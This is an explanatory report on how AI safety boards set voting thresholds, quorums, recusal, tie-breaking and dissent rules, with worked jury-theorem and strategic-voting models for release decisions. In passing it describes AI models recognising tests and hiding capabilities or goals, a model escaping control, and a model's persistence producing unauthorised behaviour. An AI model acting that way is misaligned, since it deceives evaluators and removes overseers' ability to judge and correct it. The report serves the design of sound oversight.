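# Voting thresholds, quorum and dissent rules for AI ethics and safety boards

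## What a safety board votes on and the rules it needs

An AI safety board, or AI ethics board, reviews the systems an AI company builds and either advises the company on what to do with them or makes the decision itself. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, expect virtually all such boards to decide by voting. A board that votes needs rules on how many votes carry a decision, how many members have to take part, and what happens to the views of members who are outvoted. On a small board, changing one word in these rules can let three members release a model that four of their colleagues think is dangerous.

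### The bodies and their powers

Some boards only advise. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of outside researchers on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the company remains responsible for its own decisions. All eight members reportedly warned against a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT, and the company carried on with the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI later put the feature on hold indefinitely, but by then employees and investors had objected too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, so it is hard to tell how much the council's unanimity influenced the decision. The voting threshold hardly matters for a board like this, because even a unanimous vote doesn't bind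 the company, and the influence of any vote depends on who hears about it.

Internal review groups are closer to the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a stand-in then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). A committee of the board of directors can have more power. OpenAI's four-member Safety and Security Committee has the authority to halt a release (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025). Anthropic has a trust whose financially disinterested trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so the trustees affect a release only through the directors they choose.

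### The release decision

A safety board's main decision is whether to release a new model to users. Schuett and colleagues call deployment a decisive moment, because a company should find a system's failures and weaknesses before then, and should stop if it cannot reduce the risks to an acceptable level. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Reasonable people can disagree about such a balance after seeing the same test results, so the rule for counting votes matters.

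A board often has more options than yes or no. A company can release a smaller version first and watch for misuse, or offer the model only through an interface where it can screen customers and restrict access. A board of seven with three options may split 3–2–2. It then needs a rule on whether the option with the most votes wins (a plurality) or whether members must vote on the options as separate motions until one gets a majority. What follows assumes the board votes on one motion at a time.

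### Thresholds and quorum on a board of seven

A board's quorum is the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. It is meant to prevent an unrepresentative group from acting for the whole, according to Purdue Extension's *Robert's Rules of Order Cheat Sheet*. Schuett and colleagues regard the number of members who could form a majority as a natural quorum, which would be four on a board with seven members and one vote each.

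The threshold is the number or share of votes a motion needs to pass. A simple majority means more than half, either of the votes cast or of the members present, and the board's rules have to specify which. Suppose four members attend and the rule is a majority of those present. Three votes carry the motion, so three people out of seven can release a model. An absolute majority means more than half of all members, which is four of the seven whoever turns up. The same three votes now fail, and every empty chair has the effect of a vote against. (Usage varies. Schuett and colleagues apply "absolute majority" to more than half of the votes, so anyone comparing two charters should check what each one counts.)

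"More than half" is also safer drafting than "50 percent plus one". On a board of seven, half is 3½ and adding one gives 4½, so a drafter who meant a simple majority of four would have required five votes. Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions*, drawn from the widely used American manual of meeting procedure, illustrates the same problem with a vote of 9 to 8.

A supermajority is any threshold above a majority and below unanimity, which requires every voting member to agree. Five of seven is a supermajority. Two-thirds of seven is 4.67, and the manual does not allow rounding down, so a two-thirds rule on a full board requires five votes. The table shows how many votes a motion needs as attendance changes.

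| Members present | Simple majority of those present | Two-thirds of those present | Absolute majority | Two-thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 (out of reach) |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

When four members meet, a two-thirds rule gives no more protection than a simple majority, since both need three votes. If a board of seven or more combines a quorum of four with a threshold of two-thirds of all members, it can hold a valid meeting at which no motion can pass.

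A blocking minority is the smallest group whose votes can stop a motion. With all seven members voting, its size is seven minus the threshold plus one: four members under a majority rule, three under five of seven, and one under unanimity. A veto is the power of one member or a named group to stop a motion that otherwise has enough votes. Under unanimity, every member has a veto. A charter could also give a veto to a single seat, such as the security expert's, and otherwise require only four votes.

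A quorum rule can create an unwritten veto. Under Robert's Rules of Order, a meeting loses its quorum if too many members leave, and it cannot then conduct substantive business. If the quorum is four of seven members and only four attend, a member who is outvoted three to one can block the motion by leaving before the vote and having someone point out that the quorum is gone.

### Abstention, recusal, proxies and ties

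A member may abstain because they lack information, are uncertain, or disapprove too mildly to vote against. The effect on the result depends on what the board counts. If all seven members attend and three vote for release, two vote against and two abstain, the motion passes 3–2 under a rule that requires a majority of votes cast. It fails under a rule that requires a majority of members present or an absolute majority, because three votes out of seven are too few, so the abstentions have the same effect as votes against. In the extreme case, four members attend, three abstain, and a single vote carries the motion under a rule that counts only votes cast. A board should expect abstentions, because members are likely to be uncertain about what an untested model might do.

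Recusal means stepping aside because of a conflict of interest. Schuett and colleagues hold that a conflicted member must abstain. Under the default in Robert's Rules of Order, a member with a direct personal or financial interest should not vote but cannot be compelled to abstain. A board that wants recusal to be mandatory must say so in its charter, and it must also decide whether recused members still count toward the voting threshold. Suppose two members of a seven-member board own shares in the company and recuse themselves. If a motion still needs an absolute majority of all seven, four of the remaining five must agree, or 80 percent. If the charter excludes recused members from the total, three are enough. Under the first rule, a recusal has the same effect as a vote against the motion, so it helps the company when the motion is to halt the company's product.

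A proxy authorises someone else to act in an absent member's place. Robert's Rules of Order excludes proxy voting unless the law or the bylaws provide for it, on the ground that it is incompatible with a body whose members are supposed to deliberate. Schuett and colleagues list narrower possibilities, such as allowing it in case of illness or for less consequential decisions. With proxies, a board would not have to wait for a travelling member to return. But proxies also concentrate votes. On the board of seven, a member who holds three proxies casts four votes, which is an absolute majority.

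A seven-member board can still tie, because a vacancy, an absence, a recusal or an abstention can each leave six people voting. At 3–3, a motion that needs more than half the votes fails. A casting vote gives somebody, usually the chair, an extra vote to break the tie, so a chair who has already voted in favour can vote again and pass the motion with the support of only three people. Under Robert's Rules of Order, the chair of a small board has the same voting rights as every other member, so the second vote exists only if the charter creates it. Anthropic's board, for example, had seven seats and one vacancy in October 2026, shortly before the company's shares began trading, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026).

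### The default outcome

A voting threshold determines when a motion passes, but not what happens to the model when no motion does. That default outcome matters as much as the threshold. For example, two charters for the board of seven could both require a five-sevenths supermajority, but one would let the company release a model only if five members vote to approve it, while the other would let the company release it unless five members vote to halt.

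| Members who favour release | Five of seven to approve | Five of seven to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Released | Released |
| 4 | Held back | Released |
| 3 | Held back | Released |
| 2 or fewer | Held back | Held back |

Under the approval rule, three members can stop a release that four want, while under the halting rule, three can get a release through that four oppose. The two charters differ only when the board splits four to three, but those are the close votes where a board most needs a rule. With a threshold of four and all seven members voting, the default makes no difference, because requiring four votes to approve gives the same result as requiring four to halt. The default matters again if the threshold rises or a member is absent.

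Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction. The effect of inaction depends on the default. Without a quorum, a model stays unreleased if the board must approve releases, but can be released if the board only has the power to halt them. A deadline can turn an approval rule into a halting rule, as when the charter treats silence after ten days as consent.

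The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains no voting rule that settles whether a tie on the company's safety committee would block a release. It gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. A separate paragraph confirms the committee's authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. A two-to-two split among the four members would block a release if the committee has to approve it, but would let it go ahead if the committee only has the power to halt it.

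### Two errors and three tests

A board can approve a model that it should have held back (a false approval) or hold back a model that was safe to release (a false block). If members' opinions stay the same, requiring more votes to approve makes false approvals rarer and false blocks more common. Requiring more votes to halt does the opposite, so a high threshold is the cautious choice only where the default is to hold the model back.

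A false approval can also be harder to reverse than a false block, but it is easier to notice. A company can release a blocked model a month later, but it cannot recall one whose files strangers have already downloaded. The harm that follows may reveal a false approval, while a false block is much harder to detect because nobody outside the company gets to use the model and find that it was harmless.

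Besides the errors, each rule has to be tested for deadlock and capture by a faction. In a deadlock, no motion to release, halt or attach conditions gets enough votes, so the default takes effect. Capture happens when a group of members with a common employer, patron or doctrine can settle the matter without persuading anyone else. On the board of seven, a faction of three can pass motions if only four people attend and a majority of those present is enough. If motions need five votes, the same faction can block them.

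The remaining test is speed, the time from the company's request to a valid decision, which matters most when a launch date is near. Small procedural clauses can greatly affect it. Under Robert's Rules of Order, a chair cannot phone the members one by one and treat their answers as the board's approval, even if all seven agree, because they had no meeting in which to debate. A video meeting is valid only if the bylaws authorise it. Delay can also arise without a vote. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's committee, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay of models twice and that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions.

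### Recorded dissent and minority reports

Members who lose a vote can have their disagreement recorded in two ways. Recorded dissent is a note in the minutes or the decision that a member disagreed, with or without the member's name. A minority report is a written statement of the losing members' reasons, attached to the decision or sent with it. A board should not assume that it will have either by default. Under Robert's Rules of Order, minutes should record the actions taken at a meeting and should not summarise what people said, so a board that adopts the manual without adding its own rules will have no reasons on file.

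Recorded dissent and minority reports also reach different readers unless the charter provides otherwise. Recorded dissent is visible only to those who may read the minutes, often just the board itself, and a board that votes in closed session can keep even the tally secret. A minority report goes with the decision to the chief executive if the board advises the chief executive, to the full board of directors if a committee reports to them, and to the public if the board publishes its rulings. This matters a good deal for advisory bodies, because an executive who receives a 5–2 recommendation to release, with two pages on the dissenters' concerns, can still act on those concerns.

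Publishing a report on a dangerous capability may itself be hazardous, for example if it describes how a model could help someone build a weapon. A board might therefore write a full report for the company and a shorter one for everybody else. OpenAI's committee has kept its proceedings closed. Citing confidentiality, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release.

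### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on the effects of these rules comes from mathematical and economic models of how a threshold changes a group's errors, and from laboratory experiments that vary the voting rule in small groups. It also comes from the recorded votes and dissents of company boards, public commissions, and committees that judge medicines, research on human subjects and spaceflight.

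Almost none of the evidence comes from AI boards. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to release the 2024 board resolution that defines the Safety and Security Committee's authority. Two months later, Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate giving Anthropic's board the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The two formal requests for delay described in Kolter's testimony are among the few facts on record about how members of such bodies vote, and Not For Private Gain had no details of when or why the committee made them.

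## What designers of AI boards have recommended

Designers of AI boards have little evidence from existing boards, so they rely mostly on judgement and comparisons with older committees. Schuett and colleagues discuss voting in the most detail. They list options for each rule and explain some of the risks, but recommend few of the options because they think most of the choices depend on the company. Later proposals are more definite. One would require a supermajority before an AI project could proceed, and another would give the decision to a named person instead of a committee.

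### Options for voting and quorum

A board could decide most matters by majority and require what Schuett and colleagues call a qualified majority, such as unanimity or 67 percent, for certain types of decision, which they don't specify. If six people vote, a charter that says "67 percent" instead of "two-thirds" requires five votes, because four is only 66.7 percent.

A charter could limit the vote to a subcommittee, or give outside experts a vote on the issue they advise on. An expert's vote could decide a close case, so the charter should also say who picks the expert. Schuett and colleagues also mention quadratic voting, though they expect most boards to keep one vote per member. Under quadratic voting, members have a budget of credits, and the number of credits needed rises with the square of the number of votes cast on a motion. A member could spend nine credits on three votes against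 a release and cancel out three colleagues who each spent one credit in favour, but would then have fewer credits for the next model.

Schuett and colleagues allow a quorum of anything from one member to the whole board. Their "natural quorum" is the number of votes needed to pass a motion, so on a board of seven it is four if the board decides by majority and five if motions need five votes. Suppose this board needs five votes to approve a release but only four to halt one, and the quorum is five for both. Three members can then prevent a halt that the other four want by staying away. Schuett and colleagues note that a board can set different quorums for different decisions, which would solve this. They also warn that a decision taken without a quorum may be void or open to challenge, so a company that dislikes a halt might contest it if too few members attended.

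A charter can permit abstention, prohibit it, or prohibit it only for some decisions, as the bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board do. A ban prevents one or two votes from carrying a motion while everyone else abstains, but it also forces members to vote when they don't know the answer. If only the company can call an extra meeting, the board cannot respond properly to an emergency. Schuett and colleagues say a charter should specify which decisions to document, what to communicate and who may read it. They don't discuss minority reports.

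They are firmer about removing members, which they say should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and should never be a response to how somebody voted. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a weaker rule for an independent body of five to seven people that would judge AI companies' public answers about who can stop a release. A majority of the other members could remove a colleague. On a body of seven that means four of the other six, so a faction of four could remove its three opponents one at a time. Requiring two-thirds of all seven members would prevent this, because that takes five votes, but two-thirds of the other six would not, because that is still four.

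### The warning about inaction

Schuett and colleagues warn that high voting thresholds and quorums could bias a board towards inaction. The effect of inaction depends on the board's powers. They suggest that a board might have the power to veto or delay a deployment, in which case the developer could release the model unless the board acted. They also suggest that a board could work like an institutional review board, which must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The developer would then have to wait for the board's approval before releasing the model.

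The warning supports a low threshold to halt. It gives much weaker support for a low threshold to approve, where inaction causes a delay and may block something that should have been approved. A purely advisory board is closer to the halt case, because the company may go ahead if the board cannot agree on any advice.

### Overriding a binding decision

An ethics board that is a separate legal entity can bind a company by contract. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the contract could let the company's directors override a board decision if they achieve "the same voting majority as the ethics board". The phrase has two possible meanings, and they don't say which they intend.

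Suppose the ethics board votes 7–0 to hold back a model and the company also has seven directors. If the directors need only a simple majority, as the ethics board does, four of them can release the model. If they have to match the ethics board's share of votes, all seven must agree. The second rule gives more weight to a united ethics board, but it also discourages dissent. After a 6–1 vote, six directors could release the model, so a member with doubts about the hold might keep quiet to protect the result.

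Neither version covers a deadlock. If a release needs five votes from the ethics board and gets four, the model stays unreleased even though the board has adopted no decision. The contract would have to say how many directors can override that default.

Even without an override clause, the board cannot physically force the company to comply. The worst legal consequence Schuett and colleagues foresee is liability for breach of contract, which a company might accept to go ahead with an important launch. They expect many companies to resist creating a board with binding powers. Where the law cannot enforce a decision, they suggest that the board can still put pressure on the company by publishing the decision, and that members can do so by resigning or threatening to resign.

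### Two designs from 2019

Schuett and colleagues built on *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (Sandler, Basl and Tiell, 2019), written for the consulting firm Accenture and Northeastern University. Sandler, Basl and Tiell drew on committees that oversee research and hospital ethics, because no AI committee yet had an established record. They deliberately recommended no single form, but wanted an organisation to settle in advance what counts as a quorum, what percentage carries a vote, whether voting is open or anonymous, whether some members have a veto, and how to report votes outside the committee.

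Schuett and colleagues found the earlier discussion by Sandler and colleagues lacking in breadth and depth, but it covered dissent more fully than their own. Sandler and colleagues asked whether a committee that writes up its findings should issue a single report or allow dissenting ones. They also considered how dissent might harm a member. An organisation could ban retaliation, or have one designated member announce every decision while individual votes and comments stay anonymous. Anonymity protects an employee who votes against the employer's product, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the same few members always vote together.

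To save time, they also suggested letting a subset of the committee, or even one member, review cases that are unlikely to raise serious concerns and either approve them or refer them to the full committee. Research committees already do this. However, the effective threshold for approving these cases can be as low as one vote. A company could exploit that by describing a risky model as a minor update, so who decides which cases qualify matters as much as the full committee's voting threshold.

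In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2019), Jordan identified the closest model as institutional biosafety committees, the local bodies that review research with recombinant DNA and dangerous organisms. Jordan recommended at least seven human members for an AI committee, including one from outside the institution, and a professional staff to keep minutes, but did not propose a voting threshold, quorum or rule for dissent.

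Jordan proposed that a second committee also review dangerous work. Local boards would sort projects into four risk groups and send the most serious, such as systems without reliable kill switches, to a federal board as well. If both boards have seven members and must approve by majority, a project needs four votes in each, so four local members could no longer approve it alone. But the project would have to wait for two meetings, and the scheme depends on the local board classifying the project honestly. Jordan cited the history of research oversight in support but gave no data on whether two reviews catch more errors than one.

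### A supermajority to approve

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the clearest recommendation of a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines the US government taking over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. Congress would authorize a civilian board of technical experts to approve or reject the project's main steps. The board would vote before and after the main training run, before staff could use the model internally, and before the model got access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it.

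Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how large the supermajority should be. Her closest precedents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, have up to five members each. On a board of five, a supermajority short of unanimity would be four votes, so two members could hold the project at a checkpoint. Because a deadlock there only delays the project, her supermajority requirement does not conflict with the warning from Schuett and colleagues about boards that fail to act.

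She argues for strict checkpoints because a model may recognise that it is being tested and hide its capabilities or goals, and because a government that fears losing a race may accept inconclusive results. A supermajority seems to address the second problem better than the first. Two of five members may well resist political pressure, but all five may vote yes if the test results mislead them.

Elsewhere she is more tentative, writing that the project "could consider" simple majorities for reversible decisions, such as changes to reporting requirements, and supermajorities for those that may be irreversible, such as deploying a new model internally or resuming training after a pause. But a reversible decision can affect later irreversible ones. If three of five members voted to relax the rules on which capabilities staff must report, the board would have less information when it next voted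 on something irreversible. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but she offers no evidence comparing thresholds.

### One objection that stops a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to have someone who can halt work without first winning an argument, just as a single "no-go" from any mission control station holds a rocket launch. This person would not report to the chief executive. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI committed to the same step. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who point out that such evaluators can look, warn and publish but cannot stop anything, would add independent funding and the authority to halt training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases above a stated level of capability, and AI agents operating outside a closed test environment.

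This gives a veto to one outside supervisor rather than to every board member. Under unanimity, a rival or an ideological faction can block a release by winning over one of the seven members, whereas a company facing a single supervisor can avoid a veto by winning over that one person. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore emphasize who pays the supervisor and who can dismiss them. They also want a record of decisions not to intervene, because the holder of a veto may never use it. Their example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but did not use its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

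Some designers would require further approval to prolong an emergency stop. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff have a designated colleague halt a training run at once. Keeping it halted would require increasingly senior approval, perhaps with a written justification within the hour and a referral to the board a few hours later if the threat seemed credible. She recognises that someone could use this power for sabotage, but thinks the need for senior approval reduces the danger, and that a slower procedure might not stop a model from escaping control in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal.

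Hastings-Woodhouse's board would make the final choice between resuming the run and extending the pause, but her rules don't say what happens if neither option gets enough votes. Suppose resuming takes four votes on a five-member board, and three members want to resume while two want to extend. Neither side could pass its motion, and the run would stay halted only if the charter said that a pause continues until the board lifts it.

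*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes an oversight board with the final say over a company's internal use of its most capable systems, and suggests that government agencies could "vet and veto certain decisions" when the stakes are high. Its list of what the board's rules should cover includes access to information, monitoring tools and disclosure to outsiders, but not how members should vote.

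### One accountable decision-maker

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want every important decision to have an owner, "not a committee, function, or title, but a person" whom others can question afterwards. They argue that responsibility can disappear in a committee. After a 4–3 vote, for example, each member of the majority can point to the other three who agreed. OpenAI already has part of this arrangement, since its chief executive or a stand-in makes the release decision.

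A single decision-maker cannot deadlock and can act within hours. But if that person works for the company, the company effectively controls the decision, so Rosenbacke and colleagues pair the executive with an outside supervisor who can stop it. They also warn that an executive who fears personal blame may be too cautious and choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge the decision by how the executive handled the evidence and warnings, whatever the outcome.

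*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the Emirati company G42 at 90 percent on having a management risk committee (a board of four senior staff), but at zero on naming a person responsible for each key risk.

The evidence for a named decision-maker consists of analogies. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the countersigning of royal decrees. They describe these as illustrations and say they don't prove that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and disclose that interest.

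### Published dissent and consensus

Nobody appears to have proposed that an AI board decide releases by simple majority and publish dissents, although each part has been suggested separately. Hastings-Woodhouse would use simple majorities for reversible decisions, and Sandler and colleagues raised the option of dissenting reports. Rosenbacke and colleagues would record every challenge before the decision and say whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored it. If a warning went unheeded, the record would name the person who overrode it. Only an outside supervisor would see the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely. The public would learn whether there was a challenge and what happened.

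Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a challenge logged after a decision shows only that somebody heard it, not that it could have changed the decision. The same applies to a minority report that members write after the model is released. A board could require members to draft their objections before the vote, though this would add some time before a launch.

No one appears to have proposed an AI board that decides by consensus without voting, either. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest with a procedure, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for employees who object to a technical decision. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would try to resolve the dispute. The employee could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and could appeal.

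Rosenbacke and colleagues support their wariness of consensus with a rule in the Babylonian Talmud. An accused person went free if every judge voted guilty, on the reasoning that the judges must have stopped looking for arguments in the person's favour. If a board always decided by consensus, its records would show only unanimous decisions, and a later reader could not tell whether all the members had been persuaded or the last objector had tired of objecting.

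## Mathematical models of how thresholds change a board's errors

Mathematical models can show how much a higher threshold reduces false approvals and increases false blocks, and which threshold suits the stakes of a decision. They also show that members may vote differently when the threshold changes, and that unanimity can then let through more dangerous AI models than a simple majority would. In the examples below, the board has seven members, all of them vote, and the company can release an AI model only if the board approves it.

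### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these models in 1785. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the members' errors are independent of each other. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises and approaches certainty (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties).

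Suppose each member independently judges a model correctly with probability 0.7 and votes on that judgement. One member deciding alone is wrong 30 percent of the time. Under majority rule, a board of three is wrong 21.6 percent of the time, and a board of seven is wrong 12.6 percent of the time.

A higher threshold reduces false approvals but increases false blocks. A board that needs five votes approves a dangerous model if at least five of its seven members misjudge it. There are 21 ways to pick five members out of seven, so the chance that exactly five are wrong is 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7², or 2.50 percent. Adding 0.36 percent for exactly six and 0.02 percent for all seven gives 2.9 percent. The table repeats the calculation for each threshold, with false approvals as a share of dangerous models and false blocks as a share of safe ones.

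| Votes needed to approve | False approval | False block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 67% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 92% |

Requiring a fifth vote removes about three-quarters of the false approvals but nearly triples the false blocks. Under unanimity, the board would approve only 8 percent of safe models.

These results depend on the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote, but whether a model is safe enough to release depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. It also assumes that members are right more than half the time. If a model conceals its abilities during testing, members may be right about such models only 30 percent of the time. A majority of seven would then be right only 12.6 percent of the time, and adding members would lower that figure further. Even on ordinary cases, a larger board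 can be less accurate than a small one if the added members are much less competent. The assumption of independent errors is the least realistic for a board whose members all read the same documents, and relaxing it changes the results a good deal.

### The best threshold when the errors differ in cost

A majority is the natural choice if the two errors are equally bad and safe and dangerous models are equally common. Neither condition is likely to hold for a safety board. Nitzan and Paroush (1984) worked out the best rule for the general case in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*. When members are equally skilled, that rule is a threshold, which takes only a few lines to derive.

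Let n be the number of members and p the chance that each is right. Let q be the chance, before anyone votes, that the model is safe. U is the loss from a false approval and D the loss from a false block. Before the vote, the odds that the model is safe are q/(1−q). Each vote to approve multiplies those odds by p/(1−p), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. If k members approve and n−k do not, the odds end up at

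(q/(1−q)) × (p/(1−p))^(2k−n)

Releasing the model risks U if it is dangerous, and holding it back costs D if it is safe. The board should therefore release when the odds of safety exceed U/D. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the threshold:

k* = n/2 + ln[((1−q)/q) × (U/D)] / (2 ln(p/(1−p)))

The board rounds k* up to the next whole vote.

When q = 0.9, nine models in ten are safe. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false block, k* is 3.56 and the same board should require four votes. If it is a hundred times as bad, k* rises to 4.92 and the board should require five votes, and if it is a thousand times as bad, k* is 6.28 and the board should require all seven. The next table gives the full ranges.

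| Cost of a false approval relative to a false block | Votes needed out of seven |
|---|---|
| 3.9 to 21 | 4 |
| 21 to 114 | 5 |
| 114 to 622 | 6 |
| 622 to 3,389 | 7 |
| Above 3,389 | No vote is enough |

The last row is a case Nitzan and Paroush identify, where the starting odds and the stakes are so lopsided that the decision-maker should consult nobody. Even before that limit, at a cost ratio of 1,000, requiring all seven votes gives an average loss only about 6 percent lower than holding back every model without a vote.

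The formula needs only a rough estimate of a release's cost ratio, which nobody can measure exactly, because on this board a tenfold increase in the ratio adds only about 1.4 votes to the threshold. Members' accuracy matters as much. If each member is right 90 percent of the time, a release with a ratio of 1,000 needs five votes instead of seven, because agreement among five accurate members is strong evidence. If each is right 60 percent of the time, even seven votes would not justify a release at that ratio.

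The formula also applies to a board that can only halt a release. On a seven-member board, requiring five votes to approve is equivalent to letting any three members halt, so at a cost ratio of 100 the board should require three votes to halt a release.

Nitzan and Paroush's theorem also covers members of unequal skill. It gives each member a weight of ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the member is right. A member who is right 90 percent of the time then has the weight of 5.4 colleagues who are right 60 percent of the time. On a board with one such expert and six such colleagues, if the errors are equally harmful and the prior odds are even, the colleagues can outvote the expert only when all six agree. If the six are right just 55 percent of the time, the board should always follow the expert. A weighted rule is hard to put in a charter because someone would have to grade the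 members, and there is little record to grade them on for a new kind of AI model.

Their theorem still assumes that a member is as good at recognising dangerous models as safe ones. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives a more general rule that does not require this assumption. Suppose members approve 90 percent of safe models but also 50 percent of dangerous ones. Because they approve so readily, an approval multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.8, while an objection divides them by five. At a cost ratio of 10, this board needs six votes to approve, where the evenly skilled board needed four.

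### Strategic voting under unanimity

The models so far assume that every member votes on their own judgement. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that rational jurors would not do this under a unanimity rule, even if they all wanted the same verdict. In the criminal juries they wrote about, conviction needs every vote. A board vote that must be unanimous to approve a release has the same structure, with a false approval in place of a wrongful conviction.

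Suppose the members of the board of seven, with q = 0.9 and a cost ratio of 10, cannot talk before voting, and one member has a private doubt about the model. Under unanimity, her vote changes the result only if the other six approve, because any one objection blocks the model. So she should ask what she would believe if all six had approved.

If the others vote honestly, six approvals mean six favourable judgements. Combined with her own doubt, these put the odds of safety at 9 × (7/3)⁵, or about 622 to 1. She needs odds of only 10 to 1 to prefer a release, so she should approve despite her doubt, as should every other member with a doubt.

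But if doubters always approve, six approvals tell her nothing. She is left with the starting odds of 9 to 1 and her own doubt, which lowers them to 3.9 to 1, so she should object. Neither pattern is stable. What is stable is for a doubting member to approve some of the time, just often enough that a doubter is indifferent between approving and objecting. (Members with a favourable judgement always approve.)

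Call the chance that a doubter approves s. A member then approves a safe model with probability 0.7 + 0.3s and a dangerous one with probability 0.3 + 0.7s. A doubter is indifferent when six approvals raise her odds from 3.86 to exactly 10:

((0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))⁶ = 10/3.86 = 2.593

The sixth root of 2.593 is 1.172, and solving 0.7 + 0.3s = 1.172 × (0.3 + 0.7s) gives s = 0.669, so a member with a doubt approves about 67 percent of the time. Each member then approves a dangerous model with probability 0.769 and a safe one with probability 0.901. All seven approve a dangerous model with probability 0.769⁷, or about 16 percent, and at least one votes against a safe model with probability 1 − 0.901⁷, or about 52 percent. Both errors are more likely than under a simple majority, where each has a probability of 12.6 percent.

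A simple majority does not create this problem on the same board. With a threshold of four, one vote matters when the other six split three to three. Those six judgements cancel out, the doubter's own judgement leaves the odds at 3.9 to 1, and she objects honestly. Repeating the calculation for thresholds of five and six votes shows a milder version of the problem.

| Votes needed | A doubter approves | False approval | False block |
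|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Never | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 11% of the time | 7.7% | 28% |
| 6 | 38% of the time | 12.1% | 38% |
| 7 | 67% of the time | 15.8% | 52% |

Requiring five votes still leads to fewer false approvals than requiring four, but the rate is well above the 2.9 percent calculated for honest voters. Each additional required vote beyond five makes both errors more common. Enlarging the board does not help under a unanimity rule either. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that the chance of a unanimous jury convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury. With the numbers used here, a board of twelve that requires unanimity would approve 17 percent of dangerous models.

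The result depends on the stakes, however. The doubter conceals her doubt because unanimity requires more agreement than a cost ratio of 10 justifies. Above a ratio of 622, where the formula sets the threshold at seven votes, six approvals no longer outweigh one doubt, so she objects and false approval falls back to 0.02 percent. The model is therefore an argument against unanimity for releases where mistakes are tolerable, such as a modest update that the company can withdraw, but not for releases where a false approval could be catastrophic and members agree that it could be.

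It also requires members to reason as if all their colleagues had approved, which is difficult for a busy committee. Laboratory experiments can test whether people reason this way.

### Talking before the vote

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model assumes that jurors don't communicate, unlike members of real boards. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) added communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, both features of actual trials. With either addition, he found that honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, meaning that no juror gains by departing from it alone. He also found that unanimity then minimises errors better than any other rule.

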